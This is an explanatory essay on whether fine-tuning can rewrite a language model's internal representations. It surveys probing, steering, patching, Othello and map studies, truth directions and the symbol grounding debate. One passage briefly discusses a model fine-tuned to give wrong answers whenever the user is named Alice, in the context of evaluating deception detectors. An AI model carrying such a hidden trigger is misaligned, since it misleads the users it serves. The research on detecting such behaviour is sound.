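# Can fine-tuning set a pretrained language model's internal representations to arbitrary values?

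## What would it mean to set a model's representations by fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece, and becomes a base model. Nearly every model that the public uses has been trained further, most often to turn it into an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the network's internal numbers.

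A common view of language models combines three separate claims. The first is that a model's knowledge has no connection to the world, because the model has only ever processed text. The second is that fine-tuning can replace that knowledge with anything, because nothing in the world constrains it. The third is that fine-tuning only changes the text a model outputs. Evidence for one of these claims can count against another, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how models work internally.

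### From a sentence to a prediction

Take the sentence "Paris is in France". The software first cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; assume here that each word is one token. Each token receives a starting vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied open model from Meta). In every layer an attention step carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

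h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ for the sum of the first two terms. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. Four tokens and 32 layers give 128 of them for this short sentence.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on "is in France" or "is in Italy". That activation can carry information about the city, including its country, but the model can't compute whether the sentence is true until it reaches "France" or "Italy". The model computes its output distribution, the probabilities of all possible next tokens, from the final activation at the last token. After "Paris is in", that is the final activation at "in", and the distribution gives "France" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

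A model's weights are the numbers that define its attention steps and MLPs. They stay fixed after training, whereas the model computes its activations anew for each text. Fine-tuning changes the weights directly and affects the activations only through them. A prompt changes the activations without changing the weights.

A representation is an activation pattern that carries information about something and that later computation uses. Setting a representation means changing the information it carries. For example, the activation at "Paris" might come to carry the information that the city is in Italy, which later layers would then use. Changing the numbers in an activation is not enough, because an engineer could rotate every activation vector in the same way and adjust the weights to compensate, and the model would produce the same outputs from different numbers.

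### How training changes the weights

In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is −log p(actual next token), which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

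Supervised fine-tuning keeps the procedure and changes the text. The model now trains on example dialogues, and the probability of the example answers rises.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources such training needs. The developer keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. LoRA restricts the kind of change a training run can make to each matrix, but the run can make such changes at every layer.

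In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. This method doesn't require example answers for the model to copy. Developers usually train a second network to predict the ratings, then use its predictions in place of human ratings. They often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the original model's.

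Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the second network. It starts from pairs of answers to a prompt x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

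These methods all score the model's outputs, and none specifies a target value for an activation. But the resulting gradient updates reach every layer the developer hasn't frozen, so training on output text alone can change the computation in any of those layers.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. To train a probe for truth, the researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records an activation h for each, and fits a direction w so that w·h is high for true statements and low for false ones. If w also separates new true statements from new false ones, the researcher has found a truth direction.

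A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues give several reasons why. The probe may have detected something that is merely correlated with the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A flexible enough probe can even learn to predict the property from noise, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

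Experiments have found gaps in both directions between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what affects the model's output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer with 74% accuracy on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studied image models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations changed the count, although a probe could read little about the count from them.

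To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. In steering, they add a vector to an activation, often the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones, and see whether the model's answers change. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used patching in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They ran a model on "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" and stored the activations from both runs. They then ran the false sentence again with a single activation swapped in from the true one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and position, and found that the positions that mattered were the city, the country and the last token of the prompt.

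A small experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the information about truth present in a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses to answer. The researchers took an existing truth probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B, in a task where the prompt instructs the model to answer falsely, and split the activations into 16,384 candidate features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Deleting these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, while deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The experiment covers one model and one task, so these percentages may not hold for others.

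Interventions can also give misleading results. A steering vector may change several features at once, and if deleting some information leaves the output unchanged, the model may have a second copy of that information elsewhere.

### Three claims

With these tools in hand, the common view comes apart into three claims:

- **A.** The model's knowledge is disconnected from the world.
- **B.** Fine-tuning can set that knowledge to anything.
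- **C.** Fine-tuning changes only the output distribution.

In the introduction to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a child states claim A: "None of the words connect to reality." The usual argument for A is that a language model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this infers how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet humans track the truth about some things as a by-product, and tracking facts might likewise help a model predict text. The reply removes an argument for A but doesn't show that A is false. Evidence against A would be internal states that affect the output and follow the facts on new statements, including when familiar wording points the other way. If those states followed common phrasing wherever it diverged from the facts, that would favour A. Even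 if the states tracked facts well, whether they refer to anything would remain a philosophical question.

Claim B does not follow from A. A thermometer is connected to the world, yet its owner can recalibrate it to read ten degrees too high, and a random number in read-only memory can't be changed even though it has no such connection. The step from A to B assumes that only a link to the world could keep a model's knowledge in place, but everything else the model has learned might also do so. For example, Paris and France occur together in rail timetables, court rulings, recipes and football reports. Fine-tuning a model to place Paris in Italy must either change what it computes for all of these or leave it with inconsistent answers. We need experiments to find out which happens, whether or not A is true.

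Herrmann and Levinstein favour a version of B when they remark that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs, like Descartes' deceiving demon. But that demon controls everything the model ever receives, while a developer who fine-tunes a base model controls only the last, usually small, part of its training.

Claim C has the same weakness as the usual argument for A. The training methods score only outputs, but that doesn't mean they change only outputs. Taken literally, C is almost always false, because new weights in the lower layers produce new activations. The version worth testing is that the model still represents what it did before, and fine-tuning changes only the readout, the computation that turns those representations into an answer.

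The strong forms of B and C cannot both be true. Imagine two fine-tuned models that both complete "Paris is in" with "Italy". In the first, the activation at "Paris" now encodes Italy, and the model's answers about the city's language, police and railways change to match. In the second, that activation still encodes France, and the last layers change the output to "Italy". Under strong B, fine-tuning can produce the first model for any fact and any replacement. Under strong C, it only ever produces the second, so it never sets a representation. Both strong forms may be false. Weaker versions can both be true, since some runs might rewrite a representation while typical assistant training mostly alters the readout.

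The two models both output false sentences, so getting a model to do this supports B very little. Strong B requires implanted claims, including absurd ones, to behave like knowledge from pretraining under rephrasing, inference, hostile questioning and internal measurement. Researchers call this property belief depth. Claims that stay shallow after serious attempts would count against strong B, though a failed attempt may only show that the training data or the method was poor. Claim C gains support if the original content remains in the fine-tuned model, still has its original effect when researchers patch it from one model to the other, and the change is in the readout. One clear case in which an altered representation causes the new answers would refute the strong form of C.

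### When does a representation count as a belief?

Much of this debate uses the word "belief", but a model's behaviour alone is not enough to tell when the word applies. A model that states that Paris is in Italy might be lying, playing a role, repeating a trained response, or reporting a changed belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model probably has a conditioned response rather than an aim of misleading Alice. It is also unclear whether a model with this kind of trigger still represents the old answer as right, or now represents the right answer as depending on the trigger. It can be just as hard to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions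 that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make it drop that identity, and they interpreted this as a real change of belief. By contrast, when the instructions set up an invented scene, a single request to stop role-playing nearly always brought the Gemini identity back.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires what a probe decodes to be mostly true on questions we would expect the model to get right. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of statements. Earlier probes that scored over 80% on common facts dropped to 40–60% when the two philosophers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

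Coherence means that the decoded values are consistent with each other. If a method decodes "Paris is in France" as true, it should decode "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence alone is also a weak test, since a method that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

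Uniformity asks for one decoding method across subjects, so that a probe built on cities also works for numbers or plants.

Use requires that the output depend on the representation in the way it would depend on a belief. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model's advice on what to take out into the rain should get worse. Use is the hardest of the four to test, because a truthful system and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would say opposite things based on them.

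Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Uniformity depended on the probe's training data, with diverse data giving truth directions that held across subjects. These results make a fair case for belief-like representations in today's models, though coherence is the weakest part of the evidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a probe's numbers are estimates, since nobody observes a model's degree of belief directly.

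Fine-tuning complicates the use of these standards. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard can still be used when a model is trained to believe a falsehood, because they require accuracy only on a suitable set of questions. A researcher can validate a probe on ordinary facts and then apply it to the implanted falsehood. They also hesitate to say how a model's beliefs before and after a change of weights should relate. A study of fine-tuning therefore has to measure both models and allow for the possibility that the truth direction has moved.

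## Do a pretrained model's internal states track the world or only the text?

A model trained only on text can still learn about the world, because text depends on the world. People write "Paris" near "Seine" because the river runs through the city, so a model that learns which words occur together also learns some geography. This counts against claim A, which says that a model's knowledge is disconnected from the world because the model has only processed text.

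A model tracks the world in a weak sense if its activations vary with the facts, so that a probe can read the facts from them. It tracks the world in a strong sense if it also combines this information consistently, applies it to situations that no training text described, and bases its output on it. Researchers have found weak tracking many times since 2021, but they have found strong tracking mainly in small artificial worlds.

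### Keeping track of a described situation

A sentence can imply changes it doesn't mention. If a chest contains only a key and somebody picks up the key, the chest is then empty. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models infer such changes. They used BART and T5, two early language models whose encoders pass information both forward and backward through the input text, so the activation at an object's first mention can reflect what happens to that object later.

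Their texts came from two sources. Alchemy texts describe several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld is a text adventure game in which a player opens containers and moves things around. The researchers fine-tuned each model to continue such texts and froze its weights. They then trained a linear probe to read the current facts about each object from the activations at the words that mention it.

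On TextWorld, the probe on T5 got all the facts about an object or a pair of objects right in 96.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most frequent state. It got every fact about the complete situation right in 53.8% of cases, compared with 9.7% for a baseline that assumes nothing ever changes. The results on Alchemy were much weaker. The probe recovered the states of 75.5% of beakers and 14.3% of complete situations, and even with an untrained network it recovered 64.9% of beaker states.

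The researchers also left out one training stage at a time. In TextWorld, a T5 model that had never trained on the game scored 94.3% on individual objects, while a network trained only on the game scored 81.2%. They concluded that the representations come mainly from pretraining. Fine-tuning appears to matter more for complete situations, where it raised BART's score from 23.2% to 48.7%.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers edited it. They took one text in which somebody drains the first beaker and another in which somebody drains the second, then replaced the first text's activation vectors for the second beaker with those from the other text. The edited activations corresponded to both beakers being empty, which neither text described. T5 then wrote instructions compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited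 texts. So its activations contained a partial record of the situation, and its output depended on that record.

Board games allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows the complete state of the world after every move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares such as "C5" and "D6", without the rules or any picture of a board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time. When the researchers retrained it without games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

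A nonlinear probe could read whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this was because the model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When the labels were changed to match, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even though the model represents the information.

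Editing the model's internal board also changed its predicted moves to fit the new position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe reported one flipped disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results by simply adding a vector to the activations. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Edits to the board still change its moves at that point in the game, so it probably uses shortcuts alongside the board.

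Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained on Othello moves. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. Training on sequences alone can therefore produce a detailed and usable model of the situation the sequences describe. But Othello is an ideal case, because the moves determine the board completely and the training data contain no mistakes, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world and gets some of it wrong.

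### Places and dates

The best-known evidence on facts about the real world comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude from that activation. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures and for several other sets of places and dates.

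R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes' R² was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for historical figures. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

A probe can score well even if the model has no map. If the activations only record which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates during its own training and put every place at the centre of its country. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance would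 be 0.5. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to other countries, but in the wrong absolute position. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error to 0.43, close to chance.

It is less clear whether the model uses these coordinates. The researchers found single neurons that responded to place or date. Fixing one of these neurons at different values changed the decade the model predicted when it completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. This is causal evidence, but it comes from one neuron and three examples, and it doesn't involve the map.

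In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of the decoding requires a language model. He repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors. The embeddings predicted the coordinates of places worldwide with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, considerably worse than Llama 2.

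Part of the gap arose because an averaged vector can't tell apart two people or places with the same name. When Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, they matched Llama 2 7B on year of death and Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, on coordinates. Most of the language models' remaining advantage lay in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. That is a serious problem for the idea of a world map. However, Gurnee and Tegmark had found good results within one country, the United States, and Barenholtz did not test those places.

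Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word statistics produce such patterns. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of the individual words. Word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

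M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

An entry is high when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. In real text, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so June relates to July much as October relates to November. The strongest patterns in a table with this symmetry are waves. If we number the months m = 0 to 11, the vector for month m has the components

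a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The first two components place the months on a circle. Later components add smaller ripples, because the amplitudes a₁, a₂, … shrink when the association between months fades exponentially with distance. Years don't wrap around, so they form a rippled curve instead, and the same reasoning applies to places in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, such as those among musical chords.

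*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that looks for such curves directly. The probe fits a set of smooth functions of a release date instead of the date itself. It recovered a curve for songs, films and books from the middle layers of Llama 2 7B. A linear probe for the year can miss this kind of structure.

These results weaken the case for an internal map, but they also count against claim A. The months form a circle in the text because the year is a cycle in the world. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words, such as "snow" and "harvest", that also vary with the time of year and so still connect the months. The same redundancy might make such a structure hard to change with a small amount of new text,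 but their experiment altered the original training data and did not involve fine-tuning.

### True and false statements

A truth direction would track the world more generally, because it would have to work for any subject. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements visibly separated. In the larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" also classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

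Marks and Tegmark's most important control was for probability. True statements tend to be likely text, so a probe for truth might only detect how likely the text is. But negated sentences can be likely and false. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although the resulting sentence is false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained a second probe to separate likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance on these statements, so the larger Llama 2 models must carry information about truth beyond the probability of the words.

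They also computed the difference between the 13-billion-weight model's average internal states for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements. Adding this difference to the model's internal states while it judged false translations had an effect of 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. Subtracting it while the model judged true translations had an effect of 0.97 toward rejecting them. A direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to fit probes, classified the translations about equally well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52.

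In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the direction for likely text classified statements badly but still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which complicates the interpretation in terms of truth. They couldn't explain this result, although they point out that truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations they used for the test. They also note that they can't distinguish truth from what most people believe, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

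Later studies disagree about how general the truth direction is. Herrmann and Levinstein found that earlier probes failed on negated sentences, but this failure depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts worked almost perfectly on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, though, they classified negated facts almost exactly backwards, rating the true ones as false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in Llama 2 13B, where the directions for statements and their negations first point opposite ways and line up only in later layers. The early layers may represent whether two things are associated, such as Paris and France, before the model processes "not".

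The disagreement is sharper for question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task usually fail on others, and that the directions for different tasks are unrelated. Transfer was better between tasks whose probes relied on overlapping parts of the activations. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations, questions and facts supplied in the prompt. It found no consistent direction in weaker models. Differences in models and training data may explain some of the conflict, since Mendozza and Søgaard also found that probes needed diverse training data to work across subjects. But a probe that works on capital cities may still fail on a medical question.

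Predicting text may produce a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects an error early in a passage can therefore predict the rest better. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data with this property. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it began to separate true from false statements along a direction, and its predictions improved.

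This could lead a model trained only on text to track truth. It also suggests a limit, because training rewards distinguishing true statements from false ones only where the two appear in different contexts. If reliable and unreliable writers make the same mistake, training does little to make the model represent it as false.

### Mapping words onto a small world

Probing experiments need a researcher to supply the labels, and the probe may contribute some of the structure itself. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, avoided probes by having the model do the mapping. They tested text-only models up to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest at the time. The prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the position of the 1, such as "north" or "east". The model then had to label grids for directions not in the prompt, such as "south".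 For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. The examples were the primary and secondary colours and 57 shades close to one of them, and the test used colours from elsewhere in the range.

The examples don't contain the answers, so the model has to infer them from relations between words. Someone who knows that south is opposite north can find south after being shown north. This works only if the relations the model has learned from text match those in the grid. If the model had stored "north" and "south" only as words that often occur together, it could not use an example of one to locate the other.

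A model might also have memorised the pairs, because tables of colour codes are common on the web. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole world, so that "north" meant east and "east" meant south, or every colour name moved to a new code. Rotation makes the memorised pairs wrong but preserves the relations. They also assigned the labels at random as a control, which destroys the relations too. If GPT-3 relied on relations, it should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds and badly in the random one.

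| GPT-3's first answer on terms not in the prompt | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms (left, up, …) | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The results follow the predicted pattern, but accuracy is low. Random guessing among the six spatial terms would be right about 16% of the time, and the scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". GPT-3's colour errors were still sensible. Its answers were on average 96 RGB units from the right colour, compared with 175 for randomly chosen colour names. Models with up to 1.5 billion weights showed little sign of the ability.

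So GPT-3 had learned part of the structure of directions and colours from text. But text alone had not fixed which direction was north. In the rotated worlds, GPT-3 adapted to a false north as easily as to the true one, and only the examples in the prompt determined which it used. Whether relations without such a fixed reference point can be about the world is a question for the philosophy of meaning.

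### Do different models arrive at the same representations?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality as they become larger and more capable, even when one trains on text and another on images. Text and images might lead to similar representations because both reflect the same world.

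Researchers compare two models by checking whether the same items have similar vectors in both, because each model has its own coordinates and the vectors can't be compared number by number. They give both models the same items, for example a set of photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item they list the nearest neighbours in each model, perhaps the ten items with the most similar vectors. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. It is 1 if the neighbours are always the same, and would be about 0.01 for unrelated models with ten neighbours among a thousand items.

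Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more similar to those of image models. They measured similarity by how many of an input's nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which is clearly above chance but means that most of the neighbours differed. They left open whether this indicates strong alignment with noise or weak alignment with large differences.

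Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, also cites as practical evidence for similar structure that methods can extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples by matching the geometries of two languages' representations. He argues that this would be impossible if models learned only patterns of word order or relations between pieces of text. Yuan and Søgaard likewise found that their seven Othello models had learned very similar features of the board.

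But convergence between language models also has a simpler explanation. The work of Karkada and colleagues implies that any two models trained on text with the same symmetries should form the same circles and curves. The models would then agree because of the statistics of the text, whether or not either one does anything further with these shapes. Agreement between text and image models is harder to explain this way, because captions and photographs resemble each other mostly through the things they depict. It is therefore more relevant evidence against claim A, but with a score of only 0.16, it is rather weak.

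### Accurate predictions without a coherent world

The strongest contrary evidence comes from models that predict almost perfectly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. By the usual standards, the models had learned the street map, since they nearly always produced legal turns when given a start and a destination, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

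The researchers then tested whether the models treated the map consistently. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. If two routes lead to different places, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other. Models trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the models' answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over other streets in physically impossible ways.

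The inconsistency had practical effects. Forcing a random detour at 1% of turns cut the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two thirds for a model trained on shortest routes. A model trained on random walks through the city did far better. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the consistency tests, while the version trained on championship games did not. Random data cover far more of the possible situations than skilled play or efficient routes, which leave most of them out. Ordinary text is probably more like the efficient routes than the random walks, because people write about a small and unrepresentative selection of what could happen.

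Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a similar idea to physics. They trained a model on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A model that had learned this law from the orbits should need little extra training to apply it.

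This model didn't recover the law. It predicted forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula to summarise its predictions, they got formulas that looked nothing like Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb for particular cases instead of a general law.

The conclusion fits the evidence, but the test was demanding. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, so a system can predict positions without representing forces. The model may have tracked the shapes of orbits well, or it may have represented something closer to Newton's law that the fine-tuning failed to use. In either case, accurate predictions were not enough to establish what the model had learned, and a short fine-tuning run did not produce Newton's law.

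Neither experiment used a general-purpose language model, which is trained on much of the internet and can learn from textbooks and maps as well as examples. Still, both results show that a probe can succeed even when a system's model of the world is incoherent. The Manhattan models, for example, passed the probing test but failed the consistency tests on the same streets.

### Which facts do models track?

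The evidence for tracking in the strong sense is best for Othello boards. A probe can recover the board almost perfectly from the model's internal states, and editing those states changes the model's moves as predicted, even for impossible positions. The evidence is next best for simple statements about well-known facts. The larger models contain information about whether these statements are true, which affects their answers and can conflict with how probable the wording is. Researchers still disagree about how well a single direction for truth generalizes across subjects.

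A pretrained model's internal states track the world unevenly in situations with many changes, as with the beakers, and for obscure places, such as those in New York. Tracking is also uneven where the training data cover only a narrow selection of cases, even if the model predicts typical cases very well.

Word statistics explain much of what probes have found about the positions of cities, the dates of historical figures and the circular arrangement of months. A language model may do more with this information than a static embedding can, but showing that requires interventions and consistency tests, which researchers have barely begun for places and dates.

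Claim A is therefore false if it means that nothing inside a model varies with the facts. It is still plausible that much of a model's knowledge consists of partly overlapping associations, and that only some of it forms a consistent whole. This matters for claim B because replacing one entry in a consistent map may be a very different task from replacing hundreds of loosely connected associations.

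## Can a system trained only on text represent the world at all?

An internal state can vary with the facts without being about them. For example, the width of a tree's rings varies with past rainfall, but the rings aren't about rainfall, because they can't be wrong about it. Probes show that a model's activations carry information about places, dates and the truth of simple statements. A defender of claim A can accept this and still hold that the activations, like the rings, mean something only to the people who read them.

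Philosophers discuss this as a problem of grounding. Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the particular thing it is about. For example, the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both about the city. Without this connection, a model's internal states would not be about Paris, so fine-tuning could not give it false beliefs about the city.

### The dictionary and the octopus

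The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, when many AI programs worked by manipulating symbols according to rules. A learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary faces this problem. The learner looks up one string of unfamiliar shapes and finds only more unfamiliar shapes. The learner can keep looking them up forever without finding out what any of them stands for.

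In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad estimates that a speaker needs to ground only around 1,000 words by connecting them directly to the world, because dictionary definitions can supply the rest. Grounding those words requires the ability to recognise and handle the things they name. A text-only chatbot can't do this for any word, so Harnad thinks its output is meaningful only to its users.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning, for them, is a relation

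M ⊆ E × I

which pairs each expression in E with the communicative intents in I that people can use it to evoke. Somebody who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window, which lies outside language.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that castaway's place. It handles small talk well. When the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without knowing what a coconut is. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.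 Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to things.

The argument has three premises:

1. Training gives a language model only the form of language.
2. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a system to learn that relation.

Text-only base models satisfy premise 1, and premise 2 is largely a definition. The argument therefore depends on premise 3.

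Bender and Koller supported their claim about meaning partly with a prediction about behaviour. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models often give plausible answers to such requests, which counts against the prediction. The claim about meaning could still be true, because the octopus might mean nothing by its messages even if nobody ever detected it.

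Patel and Pavlick's rotated compass gives a better reason to accept premise 3, because the relations between direction words can't determine which direction "north" names.

But this supports the conclusion only if the training text itself must reveal what a model's states refer to. Reference might depend on where the text came from. The people who wrote "north" were referring to north, and a model trained on their writing could be related to that direction in some way without being able to tell which direction it is. To decide whether this relation is enough for the model to represent north, we need a theory of what makes anything a representation.

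### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take their theory of representation from work on animal minds. The theory is a form of teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by its biological or learned function. On their account, a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection and has the function of carrying that information.

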